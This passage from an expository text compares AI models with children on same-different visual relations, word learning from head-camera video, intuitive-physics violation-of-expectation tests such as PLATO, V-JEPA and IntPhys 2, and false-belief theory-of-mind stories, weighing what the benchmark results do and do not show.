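Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found a network that passed this kind of test. They used four kinds of object: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real objects. Each network trained on 6,400 pictures of one kind, then had to judge pairs of unfamiliar objects of each kind as same or different. Networks that started from random weights stayed at chance on squiggles, as in 2018. The best results came from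 a vision transformer, a design that can compare any two parts of a picture directly. It had already learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. That earlier training, called CLIP, did not include the same-different task.

| Trained on pairs of | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

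The network trained on squiggles seems to have learned a general relation. To test whether it was only checking for identical patches of pixels, the researchers also showed it realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects at different angles, where no two objects matched pixel for pixel. Transformers with CLIP training still got 80 to 90 percent right in these scenes without further training. However, one of the five training runs on squiggles generalised much less well.

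The network trained on photographs scored 100 percent on new photographs but only 50 percent on squiggles, no better than guessing. Colour and texture probably explain much of the gap. A network of the same design trained on coloured shapes answered "same" for 89 percent of pairs that shared a colour and texture but had different outlines. After training on shapes masked in plain grey, the figure was 2 percent. An examiner who tested the first network only on new photographs would have concluded that it understood sameness.

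These results refute the claim that neural networks can only recognise categories, but they do not show that networks learn the relation as children do. Tartaglini and colleagues note that infants under a year old can generalise it from fewer than ten examples. Judging one relation between two objects is also a much smaller achievement than the reasoning people expect of a five-year-old.

### Current models

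By 2026 the largest vision-language models could handle a harder version of the problem. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed models two sample pictures with the same nonsense name. The objects in both might, for example, run small, large, small. The model then had to choose which of two other pictures shared the name. One repeated the size pattern with new objects, and the other reused the original objects in a different pattern. To choose the first, a model has to find a relation within each picture and match it across the pictures.

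GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching relation every time. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose it in only 32 and 43 percent of trials, but when told to think step by step, they did so in 83 and 100 percent. The low scores therefore understated what the small models could do. On another relation, numerical equality, GPT-5.4 scored only 82.5 percent.

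Minegishi and colleagues liken the difference between small and large models to children's development, because young children tend to choose the familiar objects and adults the relation. Their evidence supports the claim that models and children make similar choices, but not that they arrive at them in the same way. The models also chose the relation less often when colours and sizes varied slightly, even though every "red" object was still red and every "small" one still small. One small open model, Gemma-4-E4B, went from choosing the relation about 75 percent of the time to about 50 percent.

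*Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision* (2025) reports that models still fail at simpler-looking visual judgements, such as deciding whether two shapes are congruent. It attributes these failures to designs that summarise the picture once and then reason in words, because the summary leaves out necessary detail.

Some of these failures may occur because the models don't perceive the shapes accurately. *Forgotten Polygons* (2025) found that the vision components of several models separated triangles and squares clearly but often failed to separate less common shapes. If a model represents a seven-sided figure and an eight-sided one almost identically, it will classify them as the same however well it has learned the relation. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models did much better with the outlines of recognisable objects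 than with abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect with both.

*Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes in a scene correctly 96.5 percent of the time, and was right 95.9 percent of the time about whether a single cropped shape belonged to a target class. But it counted the shapes of that class correctly in only 72 percent of scenes. The paper concludes that most of the model's counting errors do not come from missing or misreading individual shapes, but these percentages alone do not establish that, because small errors add up. If the model had a 95.9 percent chance of being right about each shape independently, it would get all of eight shapes right only about 72 percent of the time, and some scenes contained more than forty.

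### Learning from a child's own video

Current models train on far more pictures than any child sees. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a network can learn from a child's own experience. It uses 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 percent of the child's waking hours in that period. The video yielded 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly speech directed at the child.

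The model turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance occurred together and less alike if they did not. The training data doesn't label which object a word refers to. In the test, the model receives a word, such as "ball", and four pictures, and chooses the picture whose numbers are closest to the word's.

On frames from the child's surroundings, the child-trained model chose correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A copy trained with the frames and utterances randomly re-paired scored 26.7 percent, so the model had learned from which words occurred with which sights. The web-trained CLIP model scored only 66.7 percent on the same frames. But on pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, the child-trained model fell to 34.7 percent, while CLIP reached 99.4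 percent.

One of the model's mistakes resembles the error caused by the tag on the horse photographs. The adults mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, and the model came to associate the word with sand.

The test measured whether the model could match a noun to a picture of the right category. It did not cover verbs, sentences or reasoning. The result weakened the argument that first words are too hard for children to learn without built-in knowledge about language, since the model learned some words without any. It does not show that children learn in the same way, because the model was trained on still frames instead of continuous events and on transcripts instead of speech, and it went through the same recordings many times.

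Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that such differences undermine any conclusion about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) answered part of his objection by training a model on the recordings only once and in order. That model also learned to match words to objects. Vong and Lake extended the original work to three children in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) and found that the result held for all of them.

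Results were much worse on a broader test. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of head-camera video from 31 children, then tested the models on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction in about 3,700 trials, using words from the training recordings. The models scored 53.6 and 50.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9 percent after training on a similar amount of data from photographs with written captions.

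This contradicts the 2024 result less than it seems to. The earlier model did best on frames from its training video and lost much of its advantage with unfamiliar pictures, whereas the new test included rare words, grammar, and both realistic and cartoon pictures.

Lin and colleagues attribute the low scores to the weak connection between what people say near a child and what the camera records at that moment. They tested this by shuffling the captions of photographs. The better model fell to chance when all the captions were shuffled, but it still scored 61.2 percent when three-quarters were, well above its score with infant video. If mismatches are the main cause of the low scores, then far fewer than a quarter of the utterances near these children can have described what was in view. That is plausible, since infant video scored 0.012 on the team's measure of how well words and pictures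 correspond, while captioned photographs scored 0.916.

Yet children learn to talk from this kind of experience. They can follow a parent's gaze, handle the object and connect a remark with something that happened a minute earlier. The team suggests that future models may need similar abilities.

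## Physics tests borrowed from research on infants

Infants cannot say what they expect to happen, so psychologists time how long they look at an event. In one experiment, a ball rolls behind the first of two pillars. In the possible version, it crosses the gap and goes behind the second pillar. In the impossible version, it never appears in the gap, yet it comes out from behind the second pillar. Infants as young as two and a half months look longer at the impossible version. Psychologists call this method violation of expectation because they take the longer look as a sign that the infant did not expect an object to behave that way.

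### Prediction error in place of looking time

Researchers cannot time the gaze of a program that predicts video, so they measure its prediction error. The program processes the beginning of a clip and predicts what comes next, and a formula turns the difference between the prediction and the actual clip into a number. Researchers call this number "surprise", but it does not imply any feeling.

The clips come in pairs that match except for one impossible event. The usual score is the share of pairs in which the impossible clip produces the larger error, so guessing gives 50 percent. Here are some invented errors for four pairs:

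| Pair | Error on possible clip | Error on impossible clip | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | No |

The program gets three of the four pairs right, or 75 percent. Pair 2 counts as much as pair 1, although the errors for its two clips are almost equal. The score also depends on having both clips in a pair to compare. The possible clip in pair 2 has a larger error than three of the four impossible clips, and no single cut-off would sort more than five of the eight clips correctly.

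### PLATO

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, used this method to test PLATO, a network they built at the AI company DeepMind. A physics simulator produced all their clips. To make an impossible clip, they joined the beginning of one possible clip to the end of another at a frame the two had in common. The possible and impossible clips therefore contain the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames, so no single frame or step between frames shows whether a clip is possible.

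PLATO's design follows a theory that infants divide a scene into objects, track each one and work out how they affect one another.

1. PLATO receives each frame together with an outline of every object in it.
2. It compresses the picture inside each outline into a code of 16 numbers.
3. A memory with a separate slot for each object combines that object's earlier codes with information about the other objects.
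4. From this, PLATO predicts every object's code in the next frame.

The researchers also built a comparison model with one code for the whole scene instead of a code for each object. Its larger version had as many numbers per frame as PLATO and about four million more adjustable weights in the part that makes predictions. For each concept, the researchers tested both models on 5,000 sets of two possible and two impossible clips, and counted a set as correct if the impossible clips produced the larger total error.

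| Concept | What it means | PLATO | Larger model without objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Objects move along unbroken paths | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | Moving objects change direction only as inertia allows | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | Objects do not pass through one another | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | Objects do not vanish when out of sight | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | Objects keep features such as their shape | 66% | 49% |

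PLATO trained on 300,000 clips, none of which contained the events in the test. When trained on only 50,000 clips, or 28 hours of viewing, it still averaged 75 percent. It also scored between 77 and 97 percent on another team's clips, which contained unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins. Without training, it did not respond more strongly to impossible events than to possible ones, so the outlines alone cannot explain its success.

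But PLATO was greatly helped by the outlines the simulator supplied, which showed where each object ended and which object was which from one frame to the next. Babies get no such help. In preliminary work, PLATO's advantage over the model without objects was also considerably smaller when the training clips were more like the test clips. Piloto and colleagues suggest that dividing a scene into objects is most useful when a network has to deal with unfamiliar events.

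Some journalists described the work carefully. ScienceAlert called PLATO an AI "inspired by research on how babies learn", and Yale Scientific noted that it was far from an accurate model of how children learn physics. Scientific American, however, put "learns like a widdle baby" in its page's URL. In the magazine's more sober interview, Susan Hespos, who wrote an editorial accompanying the paper, said the result confirmed what research on babies had already found.

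Piloto and colleagues described PLATO as inspired by babies, meaning that this is where they got their ideas. They did not claim that the network learns like a baby, and wrote that they did not intend it as a direct model of how children acquire physical concepts.

### V-JEPA

Meta's V-JEPA does not need the outlines. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, trained it on ordinary videos with parts of the picture hidden. One network, the encoder, turns the video into lists of numbers, and another predicts the numbers for the hidden parts. Predicting these numbers instead of pixels lets the system leave out unpredictable details. It was not trained to spot impossible events.

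V-JEPA chose correctly in 98 percent of pairs on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes, but in only 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel, two other benchmarks. A network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than networks with random weights.

The comparison with untrained networks matters because clips can contain accidental clues. On GRASP's questions about whether an object has enough support to stay up, untrained networks averaged 58 percent, when guessing would give 50 percent. V-JEPA scored 98 percent on these questions, but it was not significantly better than the untrained networks on collisions, solidity and constant colour in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel. For each property and model, the researchers also chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best result. They did this for every model, which keeps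 the comparison fair, but each score is the model's best across those choices.

Garrido and colleagues also compared V-JEPA with adults on a private set of IntPhys clips, and it equalled or beat them on every property. Both did worse when the impossible event happened behind an obstacle, and their scores on these clips were correlated. This is some evidence that V-JEPA makes similar errors to people, although hidden events would be harder for almost any system.

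The researchers conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Versions of the model trained on only 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys, which supports that conclusion for the concepts IntPhys tests. The result doesn't show whether infants are born with such knowledge.

### IntPhys 2

Within months, several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,416 clips, made with a video-game engine, about permanence, constant shape, continuity and solidity. Many have realistic backgrounds and moving cameras, and objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests.

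The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle. The ball either changes direction, which is possible only with the obstacle, or rolls straight on, which is possible only without it. A program that always produced a larger error for one of these movements would get exactly half the pairs right.

The last column of scores below comes from 344 clips whose answers Meta's *Leaderboard* keeps private, so that developers cannot train on them.

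| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, private answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B (predicts video) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o (language model) | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People (majority of three) | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA 2's score on the private answers corresponds to 97 correct pairs out of 172. Random guessing would score at least that high about once in 18 attempts. The human score is more impressive than it looks in the table, because people judged one clip at a time, while the video predictors could compare two.

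Realistic scenery cannot fully explain V-JEPA's sharp drop in score, since the model also scored only 52 percent on a small subset with simple backgrounds and brightly coloured shapes. Limited memory is another possible reason. V-JEPA processes a short run of frames at a time, so if the ball disappeared before that run began, the network cannot predict its return. It might then score badly even if it has some ability to track hidden objects.

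The language models also judged one clip at a time, and a model that called every clip possible would score 50 percent. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) therefore measures accuracy on possible and impossible clips separately and reports the difference. Developers have since replaced the language models in the table, so their scores are not evidence about current models.

The prediction error might also miss information that the network has. To check, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained classifiers to sort IntPhys 2 clips using the internal numbers of several video networks. All scored roughly 55 to 68 percent. In a similar test, *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) got 57.9 percent from V-JEPA 2, compared with 50 percent from simple statistics of colour and movement. V-JEPA 2 therefore seems to contain some information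 about which events are possible, but not much that a simple classifier can use.

Training on video from children's point of view has not closed the gap either. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that a V-JEPA model trained on head-camera recordings from three young children had limited performance on IntPhys 2.

### Novelty or expectation

Psychologists still disagree about why infants look longer at impossible events. Infants may expect solid objects to follow certain rules, or the impossible scene may simply contain something newer or more eye-catching. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* raises a further possibility, that longer looking partly reflects a drive to explore and explain whatever was surprising.

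Experimenters try to reduce the effect of novelty by repeating an ordinary scene until infants lose interest in it before showing the test scenes. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that this does not solve the problem. After six-month-olds got used to an object, the experimenters showed them a new object in one condition and secretly swapped the object for a different one in another. Only the secret swap should violate the expectation that an object stays the same. Infants looked longer in both cases, so looking time did not distinguish the two conditions.

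Dunn and Bremner found that infants did more social looking (looking towards another person) after the secret swap than when they saw a new object. The study therefore weakens the case for looking time as a measure, but supports the claim that six-month-olds can tell an impossible change from something merely new.

Like looking time, a model's prediction error can rise for reasons other than a broken physical rule. Hristov and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated sphere that fell towards either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

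| Below the sphere | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, larger error | Impossible, smaller error |
| Opening | Impossible, larger error | Possible, smaller error |

On average, V-JEPA 2's error was larger when the sphere stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not anything was there to stop it. The error was smaller when the sphere fell through a solid platform than when it landed on one. Someone who tested only the scenes with an opening would have concluded that the model expects unsupported objects to fall.

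The researchers also used separate scenes to choose an error cut-off, and labelled every clip above it as impossible. This method was 80.7 percent accurate for openings but 27.1 percent accurate for platforms, where every clip in which the sphere landed normally was wrongly labelled impossible. In other tests, with a smaller version of V-JEPA 2, clips that repeated a single frame gave larger average errors than the moving originals, and shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

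The sphere experiment covers only one family of simulated scenes, and it does not show that V-JEPA 2 lacks all knowledge of physics. But it does show that researchers need a control before they attribute a larger error on an impossible clip to knowledge of physics. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, reports that a small predictive model produces larger errors when an object jumps to a random place. Hristov and colleagues found that recolouring an object, without changing its position or movement, also raises that model's error.

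However, a response to movement alone cannot explain V-JEPA's 98 percent on the original IntPhys, because that test also uses sets of four clips in which each ending is possible in one clip and impossible in another. For example, one possible clip might show a ball going behind a screen and reappearing, and the other might show no ball before or after. In the impossible clips, a ball would vanish behind the screen or appear from nowhere. If the network's error were just one amount for the beginning plus another for the ending, the two possible clips would have the same total error as the two impossible ones. The network could then get only one of the two pairs right, for the same reason that separate evidence about two shapes cannot show whether they match.

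V-JEPA must therefore have related the endings to the beginnings. It may have learned that objects persist, or only that a scene usually looks much the same after a screen moves away. Sceptics of the infant experiments raise a similar doubt about what babies notice.

Checking where the error occurs can help narrow down the explanations. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the parts of each clip where the possible and impossible versions differed and measured the error only there. A V-JEPA model trained on head-camera video from three children scored about 80 percent on continuity when they averaged the error over the whole picture. It scored 54 percent within the marked parts, so much of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture. A larger model trained on about two million web videos rose from 68 to 73 percent when they measured only the marked parts.

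For a third model, trained on video from more children, the two measures disagreed on 28.7 percent of pairs. Many of these disagreements may be noise, because the model got fewer than half the pairs right on either measure. Xu and Cai point to a parallel in infant research, where tracking which part of a scene babies looked at revealed reactions that their total looking time did not show.

### Concept hacking

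Many vision-language models can answer questions about pictures, so researchers can test their knowledge of objects without measuring prediction error. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 such models on CoreCognition, a benchmark of 1,503 questions covering 12 abilities that people develop between infancy and adolescence. The table gives scores for some of these abilities.

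| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects persist | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% |
| Working out what someone else can see | 92.0% | 43.1% | 55.2% |
| Using tools | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Average of all 12 | 87.0% | 69.3% | 74.9% |

These two OpenAI models beat people at choosing tools but did much worse at knowing that hidden objects still exist, which children learn far earlier, so no single age describes their scores. Some of the low scores may understate the models' abilities, since adding a short description of the concept to the question raised average accuracy by more than 6 percent.

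To test whether correct answers came from shortcuts, Li and colleagues made altered versions of 45 questions, a method they call concept hacking. They kept the wording and the irrelevant parts of the picture but reversed the feature that decides the answer.

Suppose a photograph shows a straight bridge that seems to narrow in the distance, and the question is whether its far end is really narrower. The correct answer is no. In the altered version, the bridge really narrows, so the correct answer is yes. A model that has merely learned to answer "no" to questions about distant bridges gets only the first right. A model that judges width only by how wide things look in the picture answers "yes" both times, so it gets the second right, but for the wrong reason.

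| Original question | Altered question | How Li and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the concept |
| Right | Wrong | It used a shortcut |
| Wrong | Right or wrong | It lacks the concept |

Most models scored above chance on both versions but below people. People scored about the same on both versions, but almost no model did. One large group of models scored well on the original questions but below chance on the altered ones. This group included GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. Another group did the opposite. Larger models were not consistently better at avoiding either pattern.

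Scores close to chance could simply mean that the altered pictures are strange and hard to interpret, because a model that cannot make out a picture has to guess. Scores well below chance suggest instead that the model is still giving the answer that was correct before the change. With only 45 pairs, though, luck can also produce low scores. If every question had two options, about one in nine models that guessed would score at least ten points below chance.

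## False-belief stories and the claim of a six-year-old's theory of mind

Children have to predict people as well as objects, and people often act on false beliefs. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists' best-known test of this ability uses stories about false beliefs, and GPT-4's score on a set of these stories led to a comparison with six-year-olds.

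### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

In an unexpected-contents test, a child hears a story about a misleading container. For example, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. The bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam reads the label and doesn't look inside. The experimenter then asks the child what is in the bag and what Sam thinks is in it.

The right answers are "popcorn" and "chocolate". A child who answers both questions from their own knowledge will say "popcorn" twice, and three-year-olds often make this mistake. To get both right, the child has to keep Sam's belief separate from the facts and work out that belief from what Sam has seen and read. Psychologists therefore treat a pass as evidence that the child can reason about another person's mind.

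In an unexpected-transfer test, someone moves an object while the person who put it there is away. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school. While John is out, Mark moves the cat to a box. The child has to say where John will look for the cat when he comes home.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says children develop theory of mind between the ages of four and six, but the age depends on the test. According to *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), psychologists first agreed on about four, until sceptics objected that false-belief stories also require language skills and self-control. Researchers then built simpler versions that track only where infants look. Children of 15 months seemed to pass these, although critics explain their behaviour by simpler processes, as they do with infants' looking times in physics experiments.

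### Kosinski's forty tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave false-belief stories to 11 language models. A research assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, 20 of each type, so that the models could not answer by recalling published ones. The models answered by continuing the text. After Sam's story, they completed one sentence in which Sam opens the bag and sees what is inside, and another in which she phones a friend about what she has found.

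In the final version of the study, each task consisted of eight stories, including one false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief was true.

| Version | What Sam learns about a bag of popcorn | What she should believe |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | She reads the label "chocolate" without looking inside | Chocolate |
| Open bag | She looks inside, then reads the label "chocolate" | Popcorn |
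| Correct label | She reads the label "popcorn" without looking inside | Popcorn |
| Informed | She reads the label "chocolate", then believes a cousin who tells her it is popcorn | Popcorn |

The other four were the same stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. The swap controls for a model being more likely to produce one of the two words, or answering from general knowledge of where things usually are.

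Several simple shortcuts fail this set. A program that assumed Sam was always mistaken would get the three controls wrong. One that repeated the label would fail when she looks inside or hears from her cousin, and one that repeated the real contents would fail the false-belief story. But a program that repeated the label unless someone looked inside or heard the truth would pass all eight versions. It could also pass the other unexpected-contents tasks, since they all used the same kinds of control. Such a rule is close to reasoning about what Sam knows, but it would fail if she learned the truth another way.

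Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model got all 16 completions right, two for each story. If its errors were independent, a model with a 90 percent chance of getting each completion right would solve fewer than one task in five, and it would need a chance of more than 98 percent to solve three-quarters of them.

The table compares the results with those from an earlier version of the stories, which had no true-belief controls. The smaller and older models solved no tasks in the final version.

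| Model | Date | Early stories, no true-belief controls | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | January 2022 | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | November 2022 | 90% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | – | 20% |
| ChatGPT-4 | June 2023 | 95% | 75% |

GPT-4 solved 90 percent of the unexpected-contents tasks and 60 percent of the unexpected-transfer tasks. Kosinski also showed it Sam's story one sentence at a time. After the sentence about popcorn, the model almost always completed the phone call with "popcorn". "Chocolate" became more likely after the sentence about the label, and certain after the sentence about Sam not looking inside.

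The published paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), describes GPT-4's score of 75 percent as "matching the performance of 6-y-old children". This compares only scores, so it is the weakest kind of claim that a model is at a child's level. The paper also considers the stronger possibility that theory of mind emerged in the models as a by-product of their improving language skills.

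Even the comparison of scores is rough, because the children's figures came from a meta-analysis of 178 earlier studies and no child took these forty tasks. Kosinski notes that he scored answers more strictly than studies of people usually do, so a more lenient rule would probably have matched GPT-4 with older children.

The ages assigned to the same models also fell sharply when the stories and scoring changed. The March 2023 version of Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) described davinci-002's score of 70 percent as "comparable with six-year-olds", but the model later solved only 5 percent of the tasks. Davinci-003 fell from the level of nine-year-olds to below that of the average three-year-old.

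### Ullman's altered stories

The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman had answered the first version of the study in the month it appeared. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), he altered details that should change a character's belief and left the rest of each story almost as it was. He removed the sentence "She cannot see what is inside the bag" from the original popcorn story and added "The bag is made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside."

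Before the change, GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent as the word for what Sam believes. After the change, it still gave "chocolate" 95 percent, although Sam could now see the popcorn. Seven other alterations had similar effects.

| Alteration | Right answer | Probability of right answer | Probability of answer to the original story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 0% | 95% |
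| Sam cannot read | She has no way to know | – | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Popcorn | 2% | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 10% | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | 0% | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | Box | 0% | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Box | 0% | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 1% | 99% |

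Every wrong answer would have been right before the change. Like the below-chance scores in concept hacking, this pattern suggests a learned answer, the usual ending of such stories, more than confusion.

Some of the items are less clear-cut than others. If Sam cannot read the label or see into the bag, neither snack is a correct answer, but the model had to finish a sentence about what she believes the bag is full of. According to the story about Mark, neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might suggest that Mark has forgotten where he put the cat.

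The model's answers also varied with the wording of the question. When it completed a sentence about what Sam, delighted with the transparent bag, loves eating, "popcorn" was the more likely word, at 58 percent. An accidental extra space in the story made "chocolate" more likely again. An extra space should not change an answer that depends on Sam's belief, but this sensitivity also makes the probability from any one wording a poor measurement.

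### Does a failed alteration expose a shortcut?

Ullman thinks that a few failures should count for more than a high average. His example is a machine that answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, much as GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed with long numbers. The machine's average is above 99 percent, but the one failure suggests that it has memorised answers.

He also argues for starting from a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind. People readily see minds where there are none, just as they see faces in clouds, so they are likely to err in the model's favour.

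Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the forty tasks, and that a few failures do not prove that a model always fails. Nor do they show how often it fails. A test-taker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Underprivileged children once failed an intelligence-test item because they did not know the word "regatta", and GPT-3.5 may similarly have lacked the concept of transparency.

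The complaint about the small sample was fair, but Kosinski's own controls largely resolved it for this model. Davinci-003 solved 60 percent of the revised tasks without the true-belief controls and 20 percent with them, so it failed the controls on two-thirds of the tasks it had appeared to solve. GPT-4's much smaller drop is evidence that the same criticism applied less to that model.

Whether the argument about swans applies depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a model sometimes works out a character's belief, one clear success could establish it, and no number of failures elsewhere would refute it. But people who hear that a model performs like a six-year-old expect it to handle ordinary new stories, so the failures matter to that broader claim.

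Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, built a larger set of 183 questions from forty stories, adding true-belief versions and up to four altered versions of each original. They tested 15 models on this set and on other tests of social reasoning. Accuracy fell on the altered stories, and they concluded that the models relied on shallow rules of thumb. The models may have been responding to the familiar form of the stories, as the horse Clever Hans responded to a cue from his questioner.

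They also tested the models on faux pas, remarks that embarrass or hurt someone because the speaker does not know something. Even the best model scored lower than a program that always gave the most common answer. Scores also depended on how the researchers asked a question. On a sample of questions about everyday social situations, GPT-4 scored 79 percent when it chose among answers directly and 72 percent when it first wrote out its reasoning.

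*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find out why models fail it. The results suggest that models often don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it, which people infer without noticing. This supports Kosinski's suggestion that the failures were partly due to transparency. But connecting what people see with what they know is part of reasoning about minds, so this gap is more serious than an unfamiliar word. Transparency also can't explain why GPT-3.5 ignored the trusted friend.

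A model's failure on an altered story is fair evidence of a shortcut only if people can cope with the same alteration. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that researchers had assumed people could, without checking. The criticism applies to items like those Ullman wrote himself. When another team tested people on altered stories, the people also did worse than on the originals, though still much better than the models.

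Some young children fail one false-belief test but pass another that places fewer demands on memory, language or self-control. Psychologists try to find which demand caused the failure and test it separately, rather than dismiss the child's success on the easier test. An evaluator could do the same with the transparent bag by asking the model whether Sam can see the popcorn. If the model answered yes but still gave "chocolate" as Sam's belief, not knowing the word "transparent" would no longer explain the error.

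The wording of a story can also add a misleading hint. In one item from Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive holds audio files "yet, confusingly" is labelled "video files", and an engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. Hu and colleagues note that "confusingly" leads a reader to expect that someone will be confused, which favours the wrong answer even before the boss's instruction. They suggest that people may be better than models at setting such hints aside when they know they are taking a test.

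A model's score on a theory-of-mind test can understate or overstate its ability. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at identifying false beliefs but scored poorly on faux pas, while Meta's LLaMA2 outperformed people on faux pas. After follow-up tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know the relevant fact, the researchers attributed GPT-4's low score to excessive caution about committing to a conclusion. LLaMA2's high score possibly came from a tendency to answer that the speaker did not know, whatever the story.

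An altered story is therefore evidence that a model used a shortcut if three conditions hold: the model's wrong answers are the ones the shortcut predicts, people mostly answer correctly, and separate questions show that the model picked up the changed detail. Ullman's items meet the first condition very well, and later results with people support the second. It is still unclear whether the transparent-bag story meets the third.

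### Giving the tests to children

Van Duijn and colleagues tested children directly instead of relying on age norms from other studies. In the spring of 2023 they compared 11 models with 37 children aged seven and eight and 36 aged nine and ten.

The younger group read a story like the one about the cat, and a harder one about one girl's belief about where another girl thinks an ice-cream van is. They also took a test of lies, jokes, sarcasm and other indirect uses of language. In one story, a girl who hoped for a rabbit receives a pile of books and says she is happy with them. The children had to say whether this was true and why she said it. The older group answered questions about long chains of beliefs, such as whether Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where a shop was.

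The models were also tested on rewritten versions of the younger group's stories. Some versions changed only the names and objects, while others kept only the kind of social situation.

Most of the larger models trained to follow instructions did better than the children on the simple false-belief story. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also beat the children on the harder one, and both fell well below the children when the story was completely new. Rewriting the indirect-language test, however, made almost no difference to the larger models' scores. GPT-4 did better than the children overall on the long chains of beliefs, while almost all the other models did worse. The team had never published that test, so copies of it in the training data cannot explain the result.

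The models' success on new stories about indirect language is evidence that they did not merely remember the originals. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that books and internet forums contain plenty of irony and white lies, but less practical reasoning about who was in the room when something moved. If so, a model could generalise well in one area of theory of mind and badly in another.

The children's scores need to be interpreted as carefully as the models'. On the simple false-belief story, which children can usually pass from about age four, the seven- and eight-year-olds averaged only 0.45 out of 1. They had to read from a screen and type their answers, and the explanation was worth two of the three points. A child who named the right place but typed no usable reason would score 0.33. A model that scored 0.6 would therefore be above these children's average, but it might not be better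 at judging where someone will look.

Some of the large models given further training to follow instructions reached the children's average across all the tests, but no model trained only to continue text did. This further training may improve reasoning about others, or it may mainly help a model give answers in the expected form. The models also differed in size and design, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

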